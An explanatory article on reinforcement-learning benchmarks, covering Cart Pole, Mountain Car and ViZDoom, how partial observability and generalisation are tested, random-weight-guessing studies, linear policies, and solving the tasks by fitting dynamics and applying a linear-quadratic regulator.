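# Small control tasks and 3D environments as tests of reinforcement-learning agents

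## What does a reinforcement-learning benchmark measure?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. To compare learning methods, researchers run them on standard simulated tasks, or benchmarks. Two long-standing families differ sharply in how much of the simulated world the program can observe. Small control tasks are physics problems whose whole state can be described by a few numbers. 3D environments show the program a first-person view, as in a video game, of only a small part of the world.

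Cart Pole is the best-known small control task. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the program tries to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The *Cart Pole* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library, lists the four numbers the program receives at each step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. These numbers describe everything about the cart and pole that affects what happens next. If they are 0.03, −0.20, 0.04 and 0.35, the cart is slightly right of centre and rolling left, while the pole leans about two degrees to the right and is falling further.

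A single frame of the video game Doom shows only part of the player's surroundings. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) made this first-person shooter a research platform in which programs play from the screen image. ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments* includes a task called Deadly Corridor, with a green vest at the far end and six shooting monsters along the sides. If the player turns left to fire at one monster, a second monster to the right may be off the screen. Doom's field of view spans only 90 degrees, according to *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), so three quarters of the surroundings are missing from the frame. The task also supplies the player's health as a number, but that number drops only after a shot has landed.

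In Kempka and colleagues' first experiment, the Doom program received images of 60 by 45 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. That makes 8,100 numbers per frame, about two thousand times as many as in Cart Pole, but they still leave out the second monster.

### The basic terms

The agent is the program that chooses actions and learns from rewards. The environment is the simulated task, with its rules, rewards and starting conditions. The state is everything about the environment at a given moment needed to predict what happens next, and the observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. Cart Pole is fully observed because the agent receives the whole state, while Doom is partially observed.

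Researchers usually write a fully observed task as a Markov decision process, or MDP:

$$M = (S, A, T, R, p_0, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $R(s, a)$ is the reward, and $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

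One run of the task from start to end is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in it is the return:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every step and ends an episode when the pole tips past 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre, or after 500 steps. Its undiscounted return is therefore the number of steps the agent lasted, and a perfect score is 500. In Deadly Corridor, the reward depends on the change in the agent's distance to the vest, and dying subtracts 100 points.

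The word "Markov" refers to a property of the state. Given the present state and action, earlier states and actions add nothing to the prediction of the next state:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \ldots, s_0, a_0)$$

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes a partially observed task by adding a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(o \mid s)$ to an MDP. The function gives the probability of observing $o$ when the true state is $s$. An MDP is the special case in which the observation always equals the state. The equation above still holds for the hidden states of a POMDP, but generally not for the observations.

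### When memory helps

That failure is why memory matters in one kind of task and not in the other. When two histories in an MDP end in the same state, whatever action is best after one is also best after the other, because the future depends on the past only through the current state. For any MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy based only on the current state does at least as well as every policy with memory.

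In a POMDP, two histories can end in the same observation but different states. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) illustrates this with a small maze in which the agent senses only the walls immediately around it. Two of the cells look identical, and an agent that always makes the same move in both loops forever and never reaches the reward. Without memory, the best it can do in these cells is choose between east and west at random. If it remembers which cells it has just passed through, it may be able to work out which of the two it is in and choose the right move every time.

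Partial observability can be mild. Without the two velocities in Cart Pole, an agent that sees the pole at two degrees needs one earlier observation to tell whether it is falling over or swinging back up. Keeping track of a monster outside the Doom frame can require a longer memory, because the agent may have last seen it many frames ago.

A partially observed benchmark does not necessarily test memory. In principle, the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory, but *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) reports that the best memoryless policy came within 20% in 60% of its test problems.

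A higher score after adding memory does not show that memory recovered hidden information. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) took simulated walking robots and hid either the positions or the velocities from the agent. More often than not, a network with memory and partial observations beat a memoryless network that received the full state. Memory cannot have supplied more information than the full state contains, so the advantage must have come from something else, such as the type of network. The result about MDPs does not rule this out, because it concerns the best possible policy, and a learning algorithm may stop well short of that. Tao and colleagues therefore propose testing the benchmark itself by training otherwise similar agents with less and with more information about the state.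 If the agents with more information score higher, memory has something to recover.

### Two ways to learn

An agent can learn a good policy directly, without ever representing how the environment works. Some methods adjust the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Others, such as Q-learning, estimate a value $Q(s, a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves its estimate a little towards

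$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Once the estimates are accurate, the agent need only pick the action with the highest value. It needs no separate knowledge of the dynamics, because the values already average over what might happen next.

An agent can instead learn the dynamics first and then plan. It uses recorded steps to fit a world model, a learned copy of $T$ and usually of $R$, and then uses the model to predict where different actions lead. In Cart Pole, the agent predicts the four numbers after a push to the left and after a push to the right, repeats the calculation several steps ahead, and chooses the push that keeps the pole up longest. A model lets the agent reuse what it has already recorded, while direct methods may need many interactions with the environment to find a good policy.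 Researchers often alternate the two stages, using a half-trained policy to gather data that improves the model.

The two families of benchmark differ in how easily an agent can model their dynamics. Hafner (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom*, observes that tasks such as Cart Pole and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, follow simple formulas and are usually fully observed. Given enough recorded steps, an agent could reconstruct their dynamics perfectly. Doom has complex dynamics and a large state space, of which the agent observes only a part. The score, however, does not show whether an agent has modelled the dynamics. In Cart Pole, for example, an agent can earn a return of 500 by modelling the physics or by learning only a reliable habit of pushing.

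### Scoring an agent where it trained

Researchers usually train and score an agent in the same environment. In the first ViZDoom experiment, which is typical, Kempka and colleagues placed the agent in a rectangular room with one stationary monster at a random point along the opposite wall. The agent trained for 600,000 steps, with 1,000 test episodes after every 5,000 steps, and the final policy then played 10,000 more episodes. That many episodes give a very precise estimate of the policy's average return in that room, but they do not measure how it would do in a different room, such as one with a pillar in the middle.

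Training searches for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected return $J_M(\pi)$ in an environment $M$, and the test then estimates $J_M(\pi)$ for the same $M$. The score therefore measures how well the algorithm solved an optimisation problem. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) criticised the field's evaluations because they showed an ability to optimise a policy but did not show whether anything the agent had learned would carry over to situations it had not encountered.

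Other parts of machine learning settled this long ago. A researcher who trains an image classifier scores it on pictures kept out of the training set. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carry the idea over by treating a benchmark as a collection of related environments. A "context", such as a level number or a friction coefficient, selects one member of the collection and stays fixed for the whole episode. Researchers train on some contexts and test on others, and the difference in expected return is the generalisation gap:

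$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

If the training and test contexts are identical, the gap is zero by definition, so it can't be used to tell whether a policy has memorised one room or could cope with any room. The gap is also about zero for an agent that acts at random, which is why Kirk and colleagues treat it as a supplement to the test return.

The usual score still has value. In 2016 it was unclear whether an agent could learn to play a first-person shooter from raw pixels at all. Kempka and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to find out, and a good score in the training room was enough to show that it could. But such a score can't rule out that the agent relies on some accidental feature of the room. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists map layouts and even simulator bugs among the things an agent can overfit to. *Building2Building*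 (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, warns that the field as a whole may have a similar problem, with algorithms tuned to the same few tasks after years of evaluation on them.

### Four levels of generalisation

How much a test shows about generalisation depends on what changed between training and testing. Four degrees of change are worth separating: new starting states, altered physics or appearance, new levels, and new games.

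New starting states are the mildest change. Each Cart Pole episode begins with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so an agent almost never starts from exactly the same state twice. For much of the field's history, "generalisation" meant coping with unfamiliar states within a single MDP, and the usual protocol tests only that. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, notes that testing a robot in new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera set-up does not establish generalisation beyond those conditions.

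Altered physics means a change to the dynamics, such as a longer pole or a heavier cart. Altered appearance, such as repainted walls, changes only the observations. When the change is numerical, its size also matters. If an agent trains with many pole lengths between 40 and 60 centimetres, a test at other lengths within that range is interpolation, and a test at 90 centimetres is extrapolation. Even changes that make a task simpler can hurt an agent's performance. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, gave agents simplified versions of the Atari video games on which they had trained. The agents' scores fell steeply, while people coped with the changes.

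New levels keep the same rules and available actions but change the layout. Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games, generates its levels from random seeds. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps and is then scored on the game's full range of levels. Agents trained on a single level tend to do poorly on others. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents using PPO, a popular learning algorithm, trained on one level for 30 million steps. They performed steadily on that level, but their rewards on unseen levels stayed low throughout training.

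New games change the rules, the rewards and perhaps the controls. Kirk and colleagues' scheme does not cover such changes, because it treats each Procgen game as a separate collection of environments and assumes that the set of actions never changes. In the strictest test of transfer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as zero-shot transfer, the agent trains in one environment and faces another with no further training. A looser test allows a few demonstrations first. Some such help may be unavoidable, because the opening frame of an unfamiliar game does not show whether a green vest is a prize or a trap.

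The four levels run from small changes to large ones, but success at one does not guarantee success at those before it. An agent could handle a thousand new mazes and still fail when the walls change colour. In their 2021 survey, Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method can improve generalisation in every setting, since a method that helps in one may hurt in another. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state or layout and 29 vary the appearance, but only 19 vary the dynamics, largely because it is easier to rearrange or repaint a simulated world than to build one with adjustable physics.

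## How do Cart Pole and Mountain Car work, and how hard are they?

Cart Pole and Mountain Car are about equally simple to describe, but they are hard in different ways. The state is four numbers in Cart Pole and two in Mountain Car, and the physics of each takes only a few lines of code. In Cart Pole, every policy earns some reward, and many very simple ones earn nearly the maximum. A simple policy also does well in Mountain Car, but an agent that pushes at random rarely reaches the goal, and until it does, it can't tell from its score what to change.

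### Balancing the pole

The modern form of Cart Pole comes from *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983). Their learner had two neuron-like units. One chose the pushes, and the other learned to predict failure, which gave the first unit feedback long before the pole fell. Neither unit modelled the physics. Barto and colleagues argued that a unit inside a larger network faces a learning problem at least as hard as this one, so balancing the pole was a reasonable minimum test for such a unit.

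In the current version, Gymnasium fixes the force of every push, so the agent can't push gently or rest. The simulator takes the force $F$ (positive to the right), the pole's angle $\theta$ (positive when it leans right) and its angular velocity $\omega$, and computes the acceleration of the pole and then of the cart. The equations are:

$$u = \frac{F + m_p\, l\, \omega^2 \sin\theta}{m_c + m_p}$$

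$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g \sin\theta - u \cos\theta}{l\left(\frac{4}{3} - \frac{m_p \cos^2\theta}{m_c + m_p}\right)}, \qquad \ddot x = u - \frac{m_p\, l\, \ddot\theta \cos\theta}{m_c + m_p}$$

Here $m_c$ is the mass of the cart (1.0), $m_p$ is the mass of the pole (0.1), $l$ is half the pole's length (0.5) and $g$ is gravity (9.8). The OCaml package *fehu*, a re-implementation written to match Gymnasium's version, lists these values along with a force of 10 and a time step of 0.02 seconds. At each step the simulator adds 0.02 times the velocity to the position and 0.02 times the acceleration to the velocity, and does the same for the angle. To alter the physics, researchers change the constants and keep the equations.

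In the state from the previous section, the pole leans right by 0.04 radians and is falling at 0.35 radians per second. Pushing the cart right for one step reduces the angular velocity to about 0.07, which almost stops the fall, while pushing left increases it to about 0.66. The agent should therefore push the cart in the direction the pole is falling.

The cart's motor is also strong. At the 12-degree limit where the episode ends, gravity accelerates the pole outwards at about 3.3 radians per second squared, while a push in the right direction accelerates it back at about 14. An agent that reacts late can therefore recover, unless the pole is already falling fast. If the agent always pushes the same way, the pole passes the limit after about nine steps.

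Keeping the cart near the centre takes slightly more thought. Suppose the cart is too far to the right and the pole is upright. Pushing left at once would tip the pole to the right, and the cart would then have to chase it further right. The agent must first push *right* for a moment, so that the pole leans left, and can then follow the pole back towards the centre. A single rule covers both jobs:

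$$\text{push right if } k_1 x + k_2 v + k_3 \theta + k_4 \omega > 0, \text{ otherwise push left}$$

With suitable positive values for the four weights $k$, this rule balances the pole and keeps the cart on the track. Such policies are called linear because the action depends on a weighted sum of the observations.

Cart Pole's original reward, from 1983, was 0 for every step that does not end the episode and −1 when the agent fails. Gymnasium still offers this scheme, but its default is now 1 for every step. Under the original scheme without discounting, every failed episode has a return of −1, however long the agent lasted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall after 20 steps gives a return of −0.82 and a fall after 200 steps gives −0.13, so the agent has a reason to delay the fall.

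### Driving out of the valley

In Mountain Car, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. Its state is its position $x$ and its velocity $v$. The agent can push left, push right or do nothing. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, from the organisation that maintains Gymnasium, gives the dynamics in two lines:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025 \cos(3x_t)$$

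$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

The action $a$ is 0 for left, 1 for no push and 2 for right, so the engine adds −0.001, 0 or 0.001 to the velocity. The cosine term represents gravity, which is zero at the valley floor, at $x = -\pi/6 \approx -0.52$, and strongest at $x = 0$, where it is 2.5 times as strong as the engine. The flag is at $x = 0.5$, just short of the hilltop. A wall on the left, at $x = -1.2$, stops any car that hits it. The simulator caps the speed at 0.07.

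Each episode starts with the car at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4. The agent receives −1 for every step, and the episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. A return of −130 means the car reached the flag in 130 steps, and a return of −200 almost always means it never got there.

The obvious policy is to push right all the time. An energy estimate shows how far that gets. Treating the motion as continuous, the car's kinetic energy at position $x$ is the work done by the engine minus the work done against gravity. For a car that starts at rest on the valley floor:

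$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 = 0.001\left(x + \tfrac{\pi}{6}\right) - \tfrac{0.0025}{3}\left(1 + \sin 3x\right)$$

The car speeds up until about $x = -0.39$, where the slope's pull becomes stronger than the engine's push. It then slows and turns back near $x = -0.24$, where the right-hand side returns to zero. Even if the engine could push the whole way from the floor to the flag, it would supply only about 61% of the energy needed.

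The policy also fails from other starting points. A car that starts at −0.6 has some height to roll down from and reaches about −0.15. One that starts at −0.4 is already close to the point where the engine and the slope balance, and it moves forward by less than 0.03.

The solution is to push in the direction the car is already moving. Every push then adds energy, like pushing a swing. Starting on the valley floor, the car climbs the right slope to position −0.24 and rolls back. With the engine now pushing left, it climbs the left slope as far as the wall. From there, a full push to the right carries it across the valley and up to the flag. The trip takes about 120 steps.

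This policy wastes some time. A car at rest at about −0.85 is already high enough to reach the flag under full power, so it doesn't need to climb the rest of the way to the wall. A faster policy starts pushing to the right while the car is still rolling left. A learner that judges an action by whether it brings the car closer to the flag will find neither policy, because both involve driving away from the flag for dozens of steps.

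### Where Mountain Car came from

The Farama Foundation's page traces Mountain Car to Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis at Cambridge. In *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control*, Moore (1990) proposed a robot that starts without a model of its dynamics and builds one from experience. The robot stores everything that has happened to it. To predict what an action will do, it looks up the most similar situation in its memory. It can then search for an action whose predicted result is the desired one.

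Moore's method learned a model, unlike the two units of Barto and colleagues. In *Variable Resolution Dynamic Programming*, Moore (1991) derived the policy from such a model by dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, in *Locally Weighted Learning for Control*, applied this approach to a close relative of Mountain Car. A frictionless puck with a weak thruster must climb a hill and arrive at the top almost at rest. Pushing straight for the goal fails here too, and the best solution begins by moving away from it. They compared two agents that learned a model on a 60 by 60 grid. One recorded only the transitions it had experienced, while the other also filled in the missing ones by fitting local equations to nearby experiences. After 150 attempts, the first agent had used 26,297 more steps than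 a perfect agent would have, and the second had used 260 more.

The comparison is between two kinds of model, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent needs a model at all. It does show how much generalising between neighbouring states helps an agent on a smooth task. Atkeson and colleagues acknowledged that their simulation had no random noise, which made it unrealistically easy for both agents. Gymnasium's Mountain Car has no noise either, apart from the random starting position.

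### What counts as solved

Researchers call each task "solved" when an agent reaches a conventional score. The convention comes from OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced. OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a page where users posted their own results, requires an average over 100 consecutive episodes.

| Version | Reward | Step limit | "Solved" average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | 1 per step | 200 | 195 |
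| CartPole-v1 | 1 per step | 500 | 475 |
| MountainCar-v0 | −1 per step | 200 | −110 |
| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | 100 at the flag, minus 0.1 × push² per step | 999 | 90 |

*OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper that introduced the library, describes these thresholds as chosen for each environment "in an ad-hoc way", for example as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent can achieve. An agent averages exactly 195 on CartPole-v0 if it lasts the full 200 steps in 19 out of 20 episodes and drops the pole at step 100 in the other.

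The two versions of Cart Pole have the same physics, and EnvPool's *Classic Control* page, which documents a separate implementation, lists only the step limit and the threshold as differences. The longer limit makes version 1 harder. At 0.02 seconds per step, an episode lasts up to four seconds in version 0 and ten in version 1. Suppose a policy keeps the pole upright but lets the cart drift at 0.3 units per second. After four seconds the cart is 1.2 units from the centre, within the limit of 2.4, so the policy gets a perfect score in version 0. In version 1 the same cart leaves the track after eight seconds, for a return of about 400, which is too low to count as solving the task. A paper that reports solving "CartPole" should therefore say which version it used.

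The documentation has not always been consistent either. An earlier copy of the Gymnasium page gave the thresholds as 500 and 200, which are the maximum returns. The angle at which an episode ends is 15 degrees on OpenAI's leaderboard and 12 degrees in Gymnasium.

The two versions of Mountain Car differ more. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* page describes the continuous version, in which the agent chooses any push between −1 and 1. The engine is 50% stronger, and the flag is slightly closer, at 0.45. Driving at full power from the valley floor still doesn't get the car to the flag, though it now reaches about −0.05 before it turns back.

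The larger difference is the reward. The agent loses up to 0.1 points per step for pushing and gains 100 at the flag. Pushing at full power throughout an unsuccessful episode loses about 100 points, while doing nothing loses none. An agent that has never reached the flag will therefore learn that sitting still is best. To meet the threshold of 90, the agent can lose at most 10 points, or about 100 steps at full power.

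The top leaderboard entry for the continuous version needed no training episodes because its author wrote the policy as a formula in advance. The learning agents below it have reported figures between 1 and 200 episodes. Users entered these figures themselves, without standardized conditions, so they are a poor guide to which algorithm is best. The formula is more informative because it shows that a person who knows the physics can solve the task without any learning.

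### Guessing the policy at random

A cleaner way to measure a task's difficulty is to remove learning altogether. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated neural networks with random weights and had each one play without any training, to see how many would happen to play well.

Around 2001, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio used random guessing to show that some popular tests for networks with memory were trivial. Oller and colleagues later turned this approach into a method for examining reinforcement-learning tasks. Its advantage is that the result doesn't depend on which learning algorithm is used or how carefully someone tuned it.

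They used three small network architectures. The simplest was linear. It scored each action with a weighted sum of the observations and chose the action with the highest score. The second had a hidden layer of four units between the observations and the scores, and the third had two such layers. For each architecture, they generated 10,000 networks, drawing every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each network then played 20 episodes. They did this for five classic tasks and repeated it with bias terms, which are constants added to each weighted sum. The run without biases took less than 20 hours on one 32-core machine.

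For CartPole-v0, more than 3% of the linear networks averaged above 195 and so solved the task. If a fraction $p$ of all networks succeeds, the expected number of guesses before the first success is $1/p$, and the chance of at least one success in $N$ guesses is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p = 0.03$, finding a network that succeeds would take about 33 random guesses on average, and 100 guesses would include at least one about 95% of the time. Oller and colleagues concluded that the task is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms. Barto and colleagues had described pole balancing as difficult in the title of their 1983 paper, but they gave their learner only a failure signal and required it to improve by itself, which is harder than finding one good network among many complete attempts.

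A linear network for Cart Pole has eight weights, four for each action. Only the difference between the two actions' scores matters, so the policy depends on four numbers, as in the rule given earlier. Random guessing works because a sizeable share of the possible choices for these four numbers pass a four-second test.

Most of the other networks scored low, and the number of networks fell steadily as the score rose, until it jumped in the top bin between 195 and 200. When sorted from worst to best, the average scores rose smoothly, so a learning algorithm should be able to get from a bad policy to a good one through small improvements. Many mediocre networks also had occasional perfect episodes when the starting state suited them. These episodes give a learner successes to learn from, but the variation makes progress hard to measure, because the same policy may last 40 steps in one episode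 and 200 in the next.

Random guessing did worse on the other tasks. The table gives the best average among the 10,000 networks without biases of each type.

| Task | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | "Solved" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 195 |
| MountainCar-v0 | −120.2 | −137.7 | −123.3 | −110 |
| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | −0.0 | 44.0 | 96.1 | 90 |
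| Acrobot-v1 | −75.6 | −77.3 | −76.0 | −60 |
| Pendulum-v0 | −811.6 | −870.4 | −635.3 | −140 |

Two other tasks are Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up a double pendulum, and Pendulum, in which it has to swing up a single one. OpenAI's leaderboard has no threshold for either, and Oller and colleagues took their figures from the best scores users had posted.

In the discrete version of Mountain Car, the best of all 30,000 networks needed 120.2 steps on average, about ten more than the threshold of 110. The paper's discussion still lists Mountain Car among the environments that simple or even linear networks can solve. By the paper's own threshold, that is true only of the continuous version, where a network with two hidden layers scored 96.1. A car that starts on the valley floor and always pushes in its direction of motion takes almost exactly 120 steps. Random guessing seems to have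 found a policy about as good as that one, without the extra timing that would bring it under 110.

Oller and colleagues tested version 0 of Cart Pole, but Gymnasium now documents version 1. A network that lets the cart drift can pass the first and fail the second, so the 3% may not hold for version 1. The researchers also averaged over 20 episodes instead of the usual 100. This makes the best networks in the table look slightly better than they are, because the top one out of 10,000 was probably also lucky with its starting positions.

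### Finding reward and representing a policy

In these results, an agent may fail because it never finds the reward or because its policy is too simple to express the right behaviour. Mountain Car is hard almost entirely for the first reason.

A good policy for Mountain Car is easy to write down. A linear network can express "push in the direction of motion" with only two weights that matter, a positive weight on velocity in the score for pushing right and a negative one in the score for pushing left. Yet nearly all of the random networks failed in every episode, forming what Oller and colleagues call a large plateau at −200 when the networks are sorted by score. Only the top 0.1% of linear networks, ten out of 10,000, averaged −144.2 or better.

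On that plateau, a car that almost reaches the flag scores −200, the same as one that never leaves the valley floor. Methods that improve a policy in small steps need slightly different policies to earn different returns, so they get no guidance there. Random pushes don't help much either, because they mostly cancel out, and escaping the valley takes dozens of pushes in a row in the same direction. Oller and colleagues therefore recommend methods that are strong in exploration, which deliberately try unfamiliar behaviour.

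Cart Pole has no such plateau. Even a terrible policy lasts for some steps, and a slightly better one lasts a few more, so every episode gives the learner a usable score.

Adding biases made the search harder. With bias terms, 99.9% of the networks of every architecture stayed at −200 in Mountain Car. This surprised Oller and colleagues, since a network with biases can represent everything that a network without them can. The reason may be that the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so with a typical weight it contributes only a few hundredths. A typical bias is about 1, which far outweighs that contribution, and the network then pushes the same way whatever the car is doing. Good policies still exist, but they make up a much smaller share of the possible ones.

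Scale probably also explains why linear networks scored nothing in the continuous version. In the discrete version, only the order of the scores matters, so even a tiny difference triggers a full push, whereas in the continuous version the weighted sum sets the strength of the push. With a velocity of 0.05 and a weight of 1, the network uses 5% of the engine's power to speed up the car, which is unlikely to get it to the flag in 999 steps. Much larger weights would work, but this distribution almost never produces them. The table is therefore evidence that linear networks with weights of ordinary size fail, but not that every linear policy would.

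### Linear policies on larger tasks

Linear policies can also be enough for tasks harder than Cart Pole and Mountain Car. *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) tests them on simulated robots that have to hop, walk or run. The largest robot is a humanoid with 376 observed numbers and 17 motors, so its linear policy is a grid of 6,392 weights, which is too many to find a good policy by guessing from scratch.

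Their method starts with all weights $W$ at zero and improves them step by step. It picks a random direction $\delta_i$ in the space of weights, changes the policy slightly in that direction and then slightly in the opposite one, and runs each altered policy in the simulator. After trying several directions, it keeps the best $b$ of them and moves the weights towards the changes that scored higher:

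$$W \leftarrow W + \frac{\eta}{b\,\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \left(G_i^{+} - G_i^{-}\right)\delta_i$$

$G_i^{+}$ and $G_i^{-}$ are the returns of the two altered policies, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these returns, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The method also rescales every observation to a common range, which deals with the kind of mismatch in ranges that hampered the random networks in Mountain Car.

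The linear policies needed about as much simulated experience as the best methods of the time, most of which trained neural networks with hidden layers. Training them took at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method. This let Mania and colleagues repeat their experiments with hundreds of random seeds, and the results varied widely from one seed to the next. Researchers in the field often compared methods using only a handful of runs, so they could easily have identified the wrong method as best.

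Oller and colleagues object to calling this method "random search". The method uses each result to decide where to look next, so it is a learning algorithm. Its success shows that good policies exist and that a simple search can reach them, which is the finding relevant to representation. Because the method learns, its success doesn't show that good policies are common.

Finding reward was still a problem for some of the robots. Several of the tasks give a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen over, so a robot can collect the full bonus by standing still. Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training so that the search would not end with a robot that only stands. The continuous Mountain Car presents a similar problem, because doing nothing looks like the safest option.

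*Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks with Evolution Strategies and Linear Policy Networks*, a later study from Leiden University (Wong, de Nobel and colleagues, 2024), separates the two problems more directly. It tested three standard gradient-based methods, which calculate the small change to each weight that should raise the return. Each method trained both a deep network and a single linear layer. The study compared these with the method of Mania and colleagues and three evolution strategies, which create new policies by randomly varying the best earlier ones. These four methods used only linear policies.

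The evolution strategies found effective linear policies for many of the benchmark tasks, while the gradient methods generally succeeded only with much larger networks. Linear policies were therefore sufficient for those tasks, but the gradient methods generally failed to find them. The extra size of a deep network seems to have helped more with finding a good policy than with representing one.

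## Why does reconstructing the dynamics solve these tasks?

An agent that can predict the next state can try out actions in its own model before taking them. In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, the rule for predicting the next state is so short that the agent can work it out from a few recorded steps, even unsuccessful ones. While the car is stuck in the valley, the agent learns nothing from its score, but it can still learn from each step how strong the engine is and how steep the ground is.

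Engineers call the fitting part of this method system identification. The whole method is a loop:

1. The agent acts, often at random, and records each transition: the state, the action and the next state.
2. It looks for the function $\hat f$ that best predicts the recorded next states, usually by least squares:

$$\min_{\hat f} \sum_t \left\| s_{t+1} - \hat f(s_t, a_t) \right\|^2$$

3. It uses $\hat f$ to predict where different courses of action lead, and picks the one with the highest predicted return. Alternatively, it trains a policy on simulated episodes inside the model.
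4. It acts on the plan and records what happens.
5. It fits $\hat f$ again with the new data included.

The last step matters because a better plan takes the agent to states it has not visited, where the first fit may be wrong.

### Cart Pole from two recorded steps

When the pole is nearly upright, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ is almost 1. With the standard constants, the equations of motion then shrink to

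$$\ddot\theta \approx 15.8\,\theta - 1.46\,F, \qquad \ddot x \approx 0.98\,F - 0.72\,\theta$$

Suppose the agent knows that the pole's acceleration has the form $a\theta + bF$ but doesn't know $a$ and $b$. In the earlier example, the pole leans right by 0.04 radians and is falling at 0.35 radians per second. A push to the right changes the angular velocity by −0.280 in one step of 0.02 seconds, an acceleration of −13.99. A push to the left gives +15.25. The agent therefore has two equations:

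$$0.04a + 10b = -13.99, \qquad 0.04a - 10b = 15.25$$

Adding them gives $a = 15.75$, and subtracting them gives $b = -1.462$. Both are within 0.2% of the true values, and most of the error comes from the small-angle approximation. The agent can't return to exactly the same state to try the second push, but it can use any two steps with different ratios of push to angle.

An agent that assumes less needs slightly more data. If it assumes only that the next state is a linear function of the four numbers and the push, it has 20 coefficients to find. Five sufficiently varied transitions, which take a tenth of a second of play, determine them all.

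The fit can also be rough, because the motor is much stronger than gravity when the pole is near upright. By the full equations, gravity would match the motor's push only at a tilt of about 43 degrees. Within the allowed 12 degrees, an agent could overestimate gravity fourfold and still get the direction right.

### What the linear-quadratic regulator adds

A fitted rule is not yet a policy. An agent that looked only one step ahead could keep the pole up while the cart drifted off the track. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method in control engineering, takes the whole future into account. It applies when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic:

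$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B F_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_t \left( s_t^\top Q\, s_t + R F_t^2 \right)$$

The matrix $Q$ sets how much deviations from the target matter, and $R$ sets the price of pushing. In such a problem the lowest achievable cost from any state is itself quadratic, $s^\top P s$. To find $P$, the agent starts with $P = Q$ and repeats

$$P \leftarrow Q + A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

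until $P$ stops changing. This is dynamic programming, as in Moore's work on learned models, but one small matrix replaces a table of values for every state. The best policy is then

$$F = -Ks, \qquad K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

For Cart Pole, with a cost of $x^2 + F^2$ and time treated as continuous, the calculation gives

$$F = 1.0\,x + 2.0\,v + 30.2\,\theta + 7.7\,\omega$$

In the example state, where the cart is at 0.03 and rolling left at 0.20, this gives a push of about 3.5 to the right. Cart Pole doesn't let the agent vary the strength of its push, so the agent uses only the sign of $F$. The resulting rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but it is the same kind of linear rule that random guessing sometimes finds, with weights that the agent has calculated.

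The positive weight on $x$ produces the detour described earlier, in which a cart to the right of centre first moves further right. This detour follows from $A$ and $B$, so nobody has to program it.

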